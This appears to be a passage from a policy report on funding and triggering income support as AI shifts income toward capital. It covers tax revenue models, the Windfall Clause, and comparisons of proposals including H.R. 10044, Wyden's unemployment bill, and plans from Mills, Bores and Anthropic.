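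Ownership may matter more than the similar after-tax incomes suggest. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) measured wealth inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). The figure was about 0.63 without redistribution. An income tax that paid for a basic income hardly changed it, while a wealth tax lowered it to about 0.15. A basic income might therefore support people for decades without making them less dependent on the payments.

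Wossnig also distinguishes countries that own AI companies from countries that pay to use foreign ones. In the second group, the capital-share formula can require payments out of extra capital income that the country doesn't have. For example, a British firm might earn £100, pay £60 in wages and keep £40 as profit. If it replaces half its staff with an American AI service costing £30, the income it generates in Britain falls to £70. Profit is still £40, so capital's share rises from 40 to 57 percent even though no British owner earns more. A British public fund with shares in the American company would at least receive part of the profit on the £30.

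Trammell and Ho note that a company's shareholders still receive its dividends if it moves abroad. But a company could avoid handing over shares by leaving before the law took effect. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so it would owe the same wherever it had its headquarters.

Universal basic capital takes decades to build up, whereas a formula can start paying within months. A legislature could therefore combine them by subtracting each person's dividends from their formula payment. At first, almost all the money would come from the formula, and the trigger would matter less as people's holdings grew.

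## Making sure the money is there when the trigger fires

A basic income that grows with the capital share starts paying out just as the tax system becomes less able to fund it. Rich countries raise most of their revenue from people's pay. When a company replaces a clerk with software, the government loses the income and payroll taxes on the clerk's salary and may collect much less on the profit that takes the salary's place.

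### The shrinking tax on wages

Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of American households pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, but that the government would collect only about 15 percent of the capital income AI generates. They assume that half of this capital income comes from new investments that earn just enough to be worth making, and is taxed at around 10 percent. The other half comes from existing assets and exceptional profits, and is taxed at about 28 percent once corporate and capital gains taxes are combined. The average is 19 percent, from which they subtract 4 points for tax evasion.

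Revenue would still rise in dollars. Suppose an economy earns $100 and pays the average federal rate of 20.6 percent, or $20.60. AI then adds $35 of capital income, which is taxed at 15 percent and brings in another $5.25. The government now has $25.85 out of $135, or 19.1 percent. If it wants existing services to keep pace with the economy, it is short by nearly 1.5 percent of GDP before paying any basic income.

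Higher taxes on wages could fill the gap for a while. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the most that such taxes could ever raise:

Maximum revenue as a share of GDP = *L* / (1 + ε*L*)

Here *L* is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people respond to taxes by working less. If ε is 0.5, for example, people who keep 10 percent less of each dollar they earn work about 5 percent less. The maximum is then 46 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30, and under 10 percent when it is 10. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP from all taxes, so the labor share would have to fall far more than it ever has before this limit became a serious problem. Voters would object to the tax rates long before that, since the rate that raises the most revenue is 77 percent even when the labor share is 60 percent.

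### What AI growth does to the national debt

Faster growth also helps the budget. Without any extra boost from AI, US federal debt is on course to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in thirty years. Dynan and colleagues estimate how far each of their four scenarios would lower that figure if Congress changed nothing.

| Scenario | GDP after 30 years, compared with the baseline | Reduction in debt, in points of GDP | Debt after 30 years |
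|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise in proportion | 16% higher | 39 | 136% |
| Only the richest fifth gain | 16% higher | 49 | 126% |
| Only the richest fifth gain, and 2 percent fewer people work | 16% higher | About 49 | About 126% |
| Only capital owners in the richest fifth gain, and 6 percent fewer people work | 35% higher | 49 | 126% |
| The same, but the gains also go to the richest fifth's pay | 35% higher | 94 | 81% |

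The third scenario has no separate estimate because its GDP and labor share are the same as in the second. Inequality by itself improves the budget, since the rich pay higher tax rates. The last two rows show how much the shift from labor to capital adds to debt. The economy grows equally fast in both, but debt ends up 45 points higher when all the gains go to capital.

Even the smaller improvements may not happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Only 2 come from higher revenue, and the rest from the effects of growth and interest rates on existing debt. Like pensions, spending on defense, schools and roads would shrink as a share of GDP. Congress has generally kept such spending roughly stable by that measure, so the economists call the improvement "at least partly illusory."

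None of these figures includes a basic income. In the earlier example, the formula pays $3,800 per adult at a capital share of 50 percent, which costs 3.2 percent of GDP a year. Borrowing that amount every year for ten years would add about 32 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio if the interest rate matched the growth rate. That would offset two-thirds of the improvement in the harshest scenario.

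### When could AI profits pay for it?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be for the public's share of its profits to fund a given payment. In the model, machines and software do a fixed fraction of all tasks and people do the rest. AI makes the machines better at the tasks they already do, but it never takes over new tasks and creates no new jobs. Slightly rearranged, the level AI must reach is

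γ\* = (1/*a*) × [*b* / (Θ(1 − *c*))]^σ × (*A*κ)^(1 − σ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| γ\* | Required productivity of AI on automatable tasks, as a multiple of automation before AI | The result |
| *b* | The payment as a share of GDP | 0.11, or about $12,000 per adult |
| Θ | The share of AI capital income that the public captures through taxes or ownership | 0.145 |
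| *c* | The share of that income that goes to operating AI and complying with rules | 0.60 |
| *a* | The fraction of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another; below 1, each kind still needs the others | 0.66 |
| *A* | The general level of productivity, with 2017 as 1 | 1.07 |
| κ | The capital stock divided by a year's GDP | 3.3 |

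The figure for κ assumes that the country invests 22 percent of its output, that 5.6 percent of capital wears out each year, and that productivity grows by 1.1 percent a year. With these values, γ\* is about 5.6. If the public captured a third of AI capital income instead of 14.5 percent, γ\* would be 3.2.

For a smaller payment, the required productivity is the earlier result multiplied by (new *b* / 0.11)^σ. For a payment of 5 percent of GDP, the multiplier is (0.05/0.11)^0.66, or 0.59, so the required productivity is about 3.3 at current capture and 1.9 at one-third. For the $3,800 payment, it is about 2.5 and 1.4. Because σ is less than 1, halving the payment reduces the required productivity by less than half.

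Nayebi bases the 60 percent cost assumption loosely on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins, and varying it over a plausible range moves the required productivity multiple from 5.6 to anywhere between 4.8 and 7.6. Plausible values of σ give 4.9 to 6.4. If 30 percent of tasks were automatable instead of 42 percent, AI would have to be 7.8 times as productive. Raising public capture from 14.5 percent to a third lowers the requirement by 2.4, but going from there to complete public ownership lowers it by only about 1.6 more.

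A more basic test is how large capital's share of income would have to be to fund the payment. In the model, the money available for the payment is Θ(1 − *c*) times the capital share. At the current capture rate, Θ(1 − *c*) is 0.145 × 0.4, so 5.8 cents of each dollar of capital income is available for the payment.

| Payment | Public capture | Required AI productivity | Required capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
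| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 | 38% |

Capital can't receive 190 percent of national income. In this model, its share reaches 100 percent when AI is about 3.6 times as productive as earlier automation, so AI can't reach 5.6 times. With current taxes and these costs, AI profits couldn't fund $12,000 per adult, however capable AI became.

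γ also probably doesn't measure productivity in the ordinary sense. When σ is below 1, raising γ while capital and labor stay the same lowers output in the model's equation. A higher γ does reliably raise capital's share, so the last column of the table is a better guide than the one before it.

That column may overstate costs, because companies have already paid for electricity and staff before they count their profits. If *c* were zero, the 11 percent payment would need a capital share of 76 percent at current capture. But the model is too optimistic about revenue, because it treats all the captured revenue as available for the new payment, although taxes on capital already pay for other things. Nayebi presents the model as a stress test rather than a forecast. Its most useful lesson is that a government planning a large payment has to raise its share of capital income first.

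### Revenue that rises with the trigger

The obvious choice is a higher tax on capital income, which brings in more as the capital share rises. But it can discourage the investment that produces the income. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, from *rents*, which are anything above that. Suppose investors would build a data center for a return of 8 percent and it earns 20. Taxing part of the extra 12 points wouldn't stop them from building it, while taxing the first 8 might. Tax officials find it hard to separate the two, because a 20 percent return on one successful project may only compensate investors for others that failed.

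Revenue from a rent tax also depends on AI companies keeping their market power. In Nayebi's model, a monopoly makes the payment easier to fund because it produces more profit to tax. If competition forces companies to pass the gain on to customers, the government has to find the money elsewhere.

Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth, because $0.25 of every $1.25 a customer pays is tax. It doesn't discourage investment, because owners pay it only when they spend. A rate of about 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. A flat consumption tax takes a larger share of poor households' income because they spend most of what they earn, but an equal payment to everyone would more than make up for this.

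A consumption tax could raise money too late for a triggered payment, because rich owners save much of what they receive and the revenue could arrive years after people lose their jobs. The United States would also have to set up a national consumption tax first. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments have responded to earlier economic upheavals with major new taxes, though sometimes belatedly. If AI systems eventually reinvested most of what they produced, there would be little human consumption to tax. For that distant case, Korinek and Lockwood favor an annual tax of perhaps 4 percent on the AI systems' capital.

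Taxes on AI use come in two main forms. A compute tax falls on chips and data centers, so it works like a tax on investment. A token tax falls on what AI models produce (a token is a short piece of text). Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to final consumers, which exempts what seems to be the most important use, businesses replacing workers, as when an insurer replaces its claims department. They argue that a general consumption tax would reach the insurer's customers anyway, while taxing the insurer's tools would make production less efficient. That makes sense if the only aim is to raise money, but Korinek has also argued, with Joseph Stiglitz, that taxing technology that replaces workers can steer companies toward tools that help workers, as long as labor is still quite valuable.

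Public shareholdings avoid some of these problems. Companies try hard to reduce their taxable profits so that their shareholders receive more, and the government would be one of those shareholders. Korinek and Lockwood describe such holdings as insurance, because they pay modestly if AI stalls and a great deal if it transforms the economy.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that a law could start public share purchases once the capital share passed a set level. Share prices would probably have risen by then, so the government would be buying its protection too late. They also suggest starting modest purchases now, which makes more sense. Borrowing to buy the shares would put public money at risk, but the risk would be limited if the purchases stayed small. A fund that bought only listed companies could miss much of the gain, since private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from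 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

*Warrants*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, are more closely tied to extreme outcomes. If a company's shares trade at $80 and the government holds warrants for 10 million shares at $100, it gains nothing unless the price passes $100. At $500, the warrants are worth $4 billion. A company might grant them cheaply in return for public land, electricity or research funding, because they cost its owners nothing unless the company does very well. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning propose a similar exchange with ordinary shares, in which a trucking company would hand some over in return for approval to run driverless trucks.

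A reserve is the only source that doesn't depend on what happens to AI. If the United States, with a GDP of $32 trillion, saved 0.5 percent of GDP a year for ten years and earned 5 percent on it, it would have about $2 trillion, enough to cover the $3,800 payment for about two years. A government with large debts could do much the same by paying some of them off, because it could borrow the money again later.

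Households can build reserves too. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes that people in countries with high household savings be allowed to withdraw part of their savings early, perhaps a third, but only after the government declares a significant and prolonged unemployment event. This costs the government little, but it doesn't help people without savings.

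| Source | If AI raises the capital share | In an ordinary recession | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital income | Rises quickly | Falls with profits | Can discourage investment or drive it abroad |
| Tax on consumption | Rises as owners spend | Falls somewhat | Arrives late if owners save |
| Tax on AI use | Rises with AI sales | Depends on AI sales | Distorts production if businesses pay it |
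| Public shares | Rise in value | Fall in value | The government must acquire them early |
| Warrants | Rise most steeply | Probably worth nothing | Worth nothing if AI gains are moderate or go to other companies |
| Reserve | Runs out if the shift is permanent | Available, if it holds safe assets | Costs money now |

A tax on capital income is the best main source of funding, because its revenue responds to the same rise in the capital share that triggers the payment, and the government already collects such a tax. For the first years, the government would also need a reserve or borrowing.

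### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also promise the money themselves. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that they commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that no firm could earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe, the proposal's lead author, suggests that the commitment apply once a company's profits reach 1 percent of gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries.

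A pledge could work like income tax brackets. The schedule here is an illustration.

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would give away about $11 billion from the second bracket and $160 billion from the third. The total of $171 billion is only about $21 for each person in the world. When the Future of Life Institute described its plans for a fund to hold such donations on behalf of everyone on earth, even the most profitable company was several hundred billion dollars short of the 1 percent line.

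Like any agreement made early, the pledge costs a company little to sign. It might also make companies less willing to take risks in a race, since the winner would keep less of the prize. But signing is voluntary, and the companies least willing to share are the least likely to sign.

This schedule also works badly if several companies succeed. Ten companies each earning 0.9 percent of world output would together give away less than 1 percent of their profits, while a single company with the same total profits would give away about 18 percent. A company near the threshold would have a reason to split itself up. The industry's total profits would be a better indicator, but then each company's obligation would depend on how its rivals did.

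Huang and Manning object that the winners may be too powerful for anyone to make them pay what they pledged under the Windfall Clause, and Bores objects to waiting for the same reason. A signed contract is somewhat safer than a plan to pass a tax later, because the company has already agreed to the terms, but somebody still has to enforce it against what might be the richest company in history. One country also can't count on the donation to fund its basic income, because the money is meant for all of humanity. A legislature should treat the Windfall Clause as a possible bonus and leave it out of the budget.

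### When an ordinary recession fires the trigger

The payments could also start without any AI windfall to fund them. Suppose a law pays every adult $3,800 a year once unemployment reaches 10 percent, and funds the payments with a tax on AI profits. A banking crisis then pushes unemployment past 10 percent. The payments cost about $1 trillion a year, while the tax brings in, say, $160 billion. A trigger based on the capital share is less likely to cause this problem, because that share tends to fall early in a recession.

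AI could cause the same mismatch. Companies can deduct the cost of chips and data centers from their taxable profits, often faster than the equipment loses value, and they can also deduct the interest on money they borrowed to pay for it. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax on such an investment can be negative. During a building boom, AI companies might therefore replace many workers while paying little tax.

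Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues are more reassuring about ordinary unemployment benefits. For each country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they multiply the rise in unemployment by what each extra percentage point costs the government, then calculate how much extra growth would pay for it. In Australia, AI would need to add only about 0.25 points to annual growth to cover a 12.5-point rise in unemployment. If AI added more than 1 point, no country's budget would get worse, even if unemployment rose by 20 points.

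These results are too optimistic as a guide to a triggered basic income. They include spending on benefits but not the taxes that laid-off workers stop paying. They also assume that government revenue grows as fast as GDP, which is unlikely if the growth goes to lightly taxed capital. In an ordinary recession, there is no additional growth. A basic income also costs far more than unemployment benefits because people who still have jobs receive it too.

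In a recession, the government should borrow the missing $860 billion or so a year, or take it from a reserve. Two years of borrowing would add about 5% of GDP to the debt, but raising taxes instead would deepen the recession. If the job losses are permanent, borrowing only postpones the problem. It may be impossible to tell a recession from permanent job losses in the first year, so the law could allow borrowing for two years and then check the capital share. If it had risen past a set level, the tax on capital income would go up automatically and the payments would continue. If it hadn't, the universal payments would shrink gradually to what the tax could support, and unemployment insurance would remain for people still out of work.

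## Judging the triggered programs proposed in 2025 and 2026

Six recent proposals would give people more help as AI did more damage to their work. Two are bills in Congress:

- The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, comes from Representative Greg Casar of Texas (August 2026). It would tax large AI companies, at rates that rise with unemployment, and spend the money on creating jobs.
- The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act comes from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon (October 2026). It would make unemployment benefits last longer when unemployment is high.

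The other four are plans, not bills:

- Michael Mills would tax company shares and pay out cash once the Job Disruption Index had stayed above 37 for six months (fall 2025).
- Alex Bores's AI Dividend would send Americans direct payments when certain economic conditions hold (April 2026).
- Anthropic has three tiers of policies, for unemployment near 5 percent, near 10 percent and above its historical peaks (June 2026).
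- OpenAI has suggested "adaptive safety nets," support that would expand as disruption grew (April 2026).

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or challenge them, so the comparisons below cover only the other five proposals. By June 9 OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000.

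### What would start each program

H.R. 10044 measures unemployment with the U-4 rate, which adds discouraged workers to the official count. These are people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year, but have stopped because they think there is none for them. A clerk who stops looking because AI now does the work would stay in this count for up to a year.

The tax would apply to the market value of the tokens a company processes or to what it earns from AI transactions, whichever is larger. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, gives the rates when U-4 is 5 percent or lower as 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of AI earnings. Above 5 percent, formulas in the bill raise both rates. U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point higher than the headline unemployment rate, which is now 4.0 percent. The tax would therefore begin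 at its lowest rates even if nobody had lost a job to AI, and the trigger would control only the increases.

Wyden's bill uses the ordinary unemployment rate as its trigger. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks instead of the usual 26 once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Before the idea was linked to AI, the Office of Senator Bennet (2025) described a bill that would also have added weeks automatically when unemployment rose, and presented it as preparation for the next recession.

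Anthropic's thresholds are much vaguer. A government following them wouldn't know which tier applied at 7 or 8 percent unemployment. The top tier is even less clear, because Anthropic describes it as unemployment at levels "never before sustained." That probably excludes the brief spike to 14.8 percent in April 2020, but the threshold could still be either the 10.8 percent of late 1982 or the roughly 25 percent that historians estimate for 1933. In a labor force of about 170 million, the difference is about 24 million people.

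Bores's triggers have a similar problem. Particle News' *New York Candidate Unveils 'AI Dividend' Tied to Measured Job Loss* lists three: a lasting drop in labor force participation, a squeeze on pay in sectors exposed to AI, and productivity gains without matching job growth. A statute would need a number for each. On a literal reading, the productivity trigger has already been met, since productivity grew over the past year while hours worked barely increased. If the statute required 4 percent productivity growth over a full year, the past year's growth would have fallen well short.

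It is also unclear how automatic the payments would be. Bores told Semafor that they would "automatically kick in on clear economic triggers," but Particle News reports that they would start only if AI is shown to replace jobs. A published statistic can start payments automatically, whereas showing that AI replaced jobs would take an investigation, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

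Mills sets precise numbers, high enough that an ordinary recession could not start the tax. The high threshold is also a political choice, since Mills finds it hard to imagine politicians and chief executives considering such a tax when nobody needs it. The drawback is that people would get nothing in a slump as bad as the one after 2008, when the index peaked just below the threshold.

### What people would receive

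Once Mills's tax starts, its rate depends on how far the index is above its healthy level of 22:

Quarterly tax rate = 0.01% × (index − 22), up to a maximum of 0.49%

At an index of 37, the tax would jump from zero to 0.15 percent of a company's shares every quarter, payable in shares or the same value in cash. The rate would then rise gradually to its maximum at an index of 71, so the design is a cliff followed by a ramp. Adults would receive 60 percent of the revenue, and the federal government would receive 30 percent to replace lost income and payroll taxes. The remaining 10 percent would stay in a fund.

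In Mills's main scenario, the tax starts in 2032 at 0.176 percent a quarter, when American companies are worth $96 trillion. It would raise about $676 billion a year, but the part that goes to 270 million adults comes to only about $1,500 each. By 2050, when 70 percent of working-age adults have no job, each adult would get $13,630 a year. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that companies' value grows 7 percent a year for 25 years. With 4 percent growth, the payment would be about $6,700.

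The early payments are the bigger weakness, because $1,500 a year is very little for someone who has lost a job in the worst labor market since the 1930s. Mills suggests payments could go only to people below some level of income or wealth. If a quarter of adults qualified, each would get about $6,000 a year.

Wyden's bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would concentrate its money on people out of work. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits by 2028, and the federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits. Full federal funding would remove the main reason states have refused the optional triggers in the current Extended Benefits program. Another section deals with the benefits people have left when their state's extension ends, since the current program can cut them off at that point.

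The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that sweeping job losses from AI would call for policies beyond ordinary unemployment insurance, and the bill contains two. A jobseeker's allowance would support people whom unemployment insurance leaves out, such as gig workers. People who lost their jobs to technological change could get "transition wages" for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrained. Only the transition wages would depend on why someone lost a job. This is sensible, because a worker whose job loss was attributed to the wrong cause would miss out on the retraining support but still get the basic benefit.

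Casar wants to give people jobs instead of cash. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, he calls a small universal basic income "dystopic" and compares relying on job training to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic." H.R. 10044 would set up a Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would be full-time, with health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid leave.

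How many jobs the tax could fund depends on AI sales and on how steeply the rate rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies sell $300 billion of taxable AI services a year and that each job costs $75,000 including benefits. The starting rate of 3 percent would raise $9 billion, enough for 120,000 jobs. The table shows the rate the program would need to employ one in ten of the additional people out of work. (These are not the bill's own rates.)

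| U-4 rate | Additional people out of work, compared with 5 percent | Jobs for one in ten | Annual cost | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.4 million | 340,000 | $25.5 billion | 8.5% |
| 10% | 8.5 million | 850,000 | $64 billion | 21% |

If AI sales had grown sevenfold by then, 3 percent would be enough even at 10 percent unemployment. The program would have trouble in an ordinary recession, when unemployment could double without any increase in AI sales.

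The money would also reach people slowly. The tax rate would adjust automatically, but applicants would then have to compete for grants and hire people. Under PRIA, the agency would also give priority to permanent jobs, which would still need funding after unemployment had fallen. By then, the lower tax rate would bring in less unless AI sales had grown.

Anthropic's proposals for the two lower tiers are detailed. Near 5 percent unemployment, they include wage insurance and tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles instead of laying them off. Near 10 percent, the government would extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people who had used them up. New graduates who had looked for a job for some time without finding one could also get these payments, which would fill a large gap in the present system.

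In the top tier, unemployment benefits would gradually move toward the same level for everyone, because after several years it is hard to justify basing them on past earnings. Anthropic also names a basic income and a sovereign wealth fund as candidates, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario. That caution is reasonable, since nobody has seen such a scenario, but a legislature can't write a trigger without a response, and Anthropic doesn't offer one for the most severe case.

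### Rules to slow the loss of jobs

Anthropic's proposal is the only one that would also allow the government to slow the spread of AI. If job losses reached the level of its middle tier and exceeded what the economy could adapt to, the company would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms. It insists that the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors.

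This is a striking position for a company that sells AI to employers, and the argument for uniform rules is sound. Falk and Tsoukalas's model gives a similar reason for acting on all firms at once. But American rules would not bind foreign competitors, and Anthropic does not say what the rules would require. A duty to give workers six months' notice would be easy to enforce, but a limit on how many people a company may replace with AI would require officials to judge why each worker had left.

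The threshold is also too high for this purpose. If unemployment rose from 4 percent to 10 percent, about 10 million more people would be out of work before the rules began. Income support can still help people after they lose their jobs, but a rule that slows layoffs can only affect future ones, so the layoff rule should have a lower threshold than the payments.

### Does the tax fall on the right thing?

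Economists' main objection to H.R. 10044 is that it taxes a useful tool. If AI companies pass the tax on to their customers, a hospital that uses AI to read scans faster will pay the same percentage as an insurer that replaces its claims department with AI. The *New York Times* asked Casar about the argument that it would be better to let companies use AI freely and then tax their profits. Casar replied that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI sales would grow as AI put people out of work. That is a reason to expect revenue to rise as more people need support, but it doesn't answer the objection that taxing a useful tool is inefficient.

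Casar makes a stronger argument in The American Prospect. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI, so they already have a tax incentive to automate. A company that replaces an employee who earns $50,000 with an AI service that costs $20,000 saves $3,825 in payroll tax, at the employer's rate of 7.65 percent. A 3 percent tax on the AI service would be only $600, and the rate would have to be about 19 percent to cancel the saving. At its starting rates, then, the tax would do little to protect jobs or discourage useful AI. Both effects would grow if unemployment pushed the rates up.

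Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts across the political spectrum would prefer changes to the general tax system. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption, and think it might not raise enough to help much with the national debt. They want broad reform of how the government taxes capital. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would also tax capital gains more fully. These reforms would reach AI profits wherever they ended up, but would be a much larger political undertaking than a new tax on a few companies.

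A serious problem with a token tax is that it may miss the companies that profit from AI. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* points out that such a tax assumes the companies that supply the computing will capture the value. If AI becomes cheap, the profits may go instead to the businesses that use it. Mills makes the same point with the early internet, when a tax on bandwidth providers would have missed Amazon and Google. Mills would therefore tax the shares of every company, including private ones, and accepts that a sausage maker might pay despite gaining little from AI.

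H.R. 10044 deals with part of this problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without buying tokens. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model to reduce workforce costs would owe the tax itself. But the company could say it adopted the model to improve its service, and an official would have to show otherwise.

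The rule that companies pay the larger of two amounts should be easier to enforce. Casar says it would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. They would also owe tax on AI they give away. If a company processed tokens worth $9 billion but earned only $5 billion from AI, it would owe $180 million on the tokens rather than $150 million on the revenue. The token amount is larger whenever the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

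Supporters also argue that the bill would do little harm if fears about AI prove wrong. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in Casar's announcement that the tax would then raise little revenue. That is true only if AI sales stay small. If AI sold well by making people more productive in their current jobs, companies would still pay billions of dollars a year for a program to replace lost jobs, even though no jobs had been lost.

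Wyden's benefits don't depend on a tax on AI use. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) presents them alongside a separate proposal to tax data center operators and end some of their tax breaks. The Tax Foundation objects to ending the tax breaks, saying investors may build data centers abroad instead. Keeping the two proposals separate helps because Congress could reject the tax and still pass the benefits, though it would then have to find the money elsewhere.

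### Whose interests the proposals serve

AI companies have an interest in what triggers a tax on them. In Anthropic's framework, new taxes on AI use are possible only in the top tier, when unemployment has passed its historical peaks. Under H.R. 10044, Anthropic would start paying soon after the law took effect. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share," but a company risks little by saying that while the threshold is far away.

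Some of the evidence points the other way. In the lowest tier of its framework, which applies now, Anthropic would let shares in AI companies help fund investment accounts. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models and admitted that this was against his economic interest. Casar's starting rate on transactions is also 3 percent. OpenAI's Sam Altman has agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that the public should own a stake in AI companies. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public-ownership plans. Their position on an actual bill would be better evidence of what they are willing to pay than their own frameworks.

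Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that political groups funded by the AI industry were spending heavily against Bores's campaign when he announced the plan. This spending is weak evidence of what the industry thinks of the dividend, because Bores had also sponsored AI safety legislation in New York.

### Why nobody chose the capital share

Anthropic's proposal and both bills use an unemployment rate as their main trigger. Mills and Bores also measure what happens to workers. A rise in capital's share of income would not trigger any of the five programs, although Anthropic lists labor's share among the figures governments should watch.

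Anthropic chose the unemployment rate partly because it is familiar and directly reflects the health of the job market. The rate is also a good trigger for the two bills because their programs exist to help people without work. If capital's share rose while everybody stayed employed, a jobs program would have nobody to hire and an unemployment benefit would have nobody to pay. The capital share suits a program that distributes income to everyone.

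Politics probably matters too, because voters worry about losing their jobs and few of them follow the national accounts. Capital's share is already at a record high, so anyone who proposed it as a trigger would have to explain why payments should start now or why the threshold should be above any level yet recorded.

The table applies the five proposals to three situations. The last column uses Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, in which labor force participation falls by more than unemployment rises.

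| Proposal | Late 2026: 4 percent unemployment, record-low labor share | Severe recession: 10 percent unemployment | Slow shift to capital: about 6 percent unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills | Nothing | Nothing, if it is no worse than 2008 | Nothing |
| Bores | Perhaps payments, because of productivity | Depends on whether AI must be the cause | Probably payments, because of participation |
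| Anthropic | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Lowest tier, or between tiers |
| H.R. 10044 | Starting tax rates | Higher tax rates | Somewhat higher tax rates |
| Wyden's bill | Regular benefits | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | Less than the 52-week maximum |

In the slow shift, Mills's index would reach only about 28 even if pay merely kept up with prices. H.R. 10044 would respond weakly because most of the missing workers would no longer be looking for jobs. Replacing U-4 with the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 would fix much of that weakness without making the bill harder to understand.

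No change of that kind would help someone who keeps a job while all the gains go to shareholders. Longer unemployment benefits and public jobs would be the wrong response to that problem, so a legislature that also wants to share those gains needs a second program with its own trigger.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. Casar introduced H.R. 10044 on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and Ro Khanna joined them two weeks later. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to its committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. The teachers' union AFT and the public employees' union AFSCME support it, but the House has held no recorded vote on it.

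Wyden announced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23 with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. Blake thought it might face long odds in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Both bills have only Democratic sponsors. The bipartisan bills that Osmonbekov describes are more modest. One would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI played a substantial part and study a rapid retraining program. Another would give companies a tax credit for training their workers in AI. Better tracking could still help a later Congress choose a trigger, particularly if it wanted AI companies to pay.

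### Which parts are missing

Wyden's bill is the closest to a working trigger, mainly because it repairs a program that already has offices, rules and a published indicator. H.R. 10044 has a clear indicator and its own tax to fund it, but PRIA reports that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Unemployment of 15 percent might well count as one, so the government could stop collecting the money when the jobs program needed it most. A narrower exception, for emergencies other than unemployment, would be safer.

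Mills's plan specifies all six parts, although officials would have to value every private company in the country. The proposals from Bores and Anthropic leave more for a legislature to decide.

| Part | Mills | Bores | Anthropic | H.R. 10044 | Wyden's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Job Disruption Index | Participation, pay in exposed sectors, productivity without job growth | Unemployment, plus other signals to watch | U-4 rate | Unemployment rate |
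| Threshold | Above 37 for six months | Missing: needs numbers | Vague: "near" 5 and 10 percent; top tier unclear | 5 percent for higher tax rates | 8.5 percent for 52 weeks |
| Response rule | Tax rises with the index; cash payments | Direct payments; a statute would have to set the formula | Definite in the lower tiers, missing in the top one | Tax rates rise by formula; agency awards job grants | Benefits last longer |
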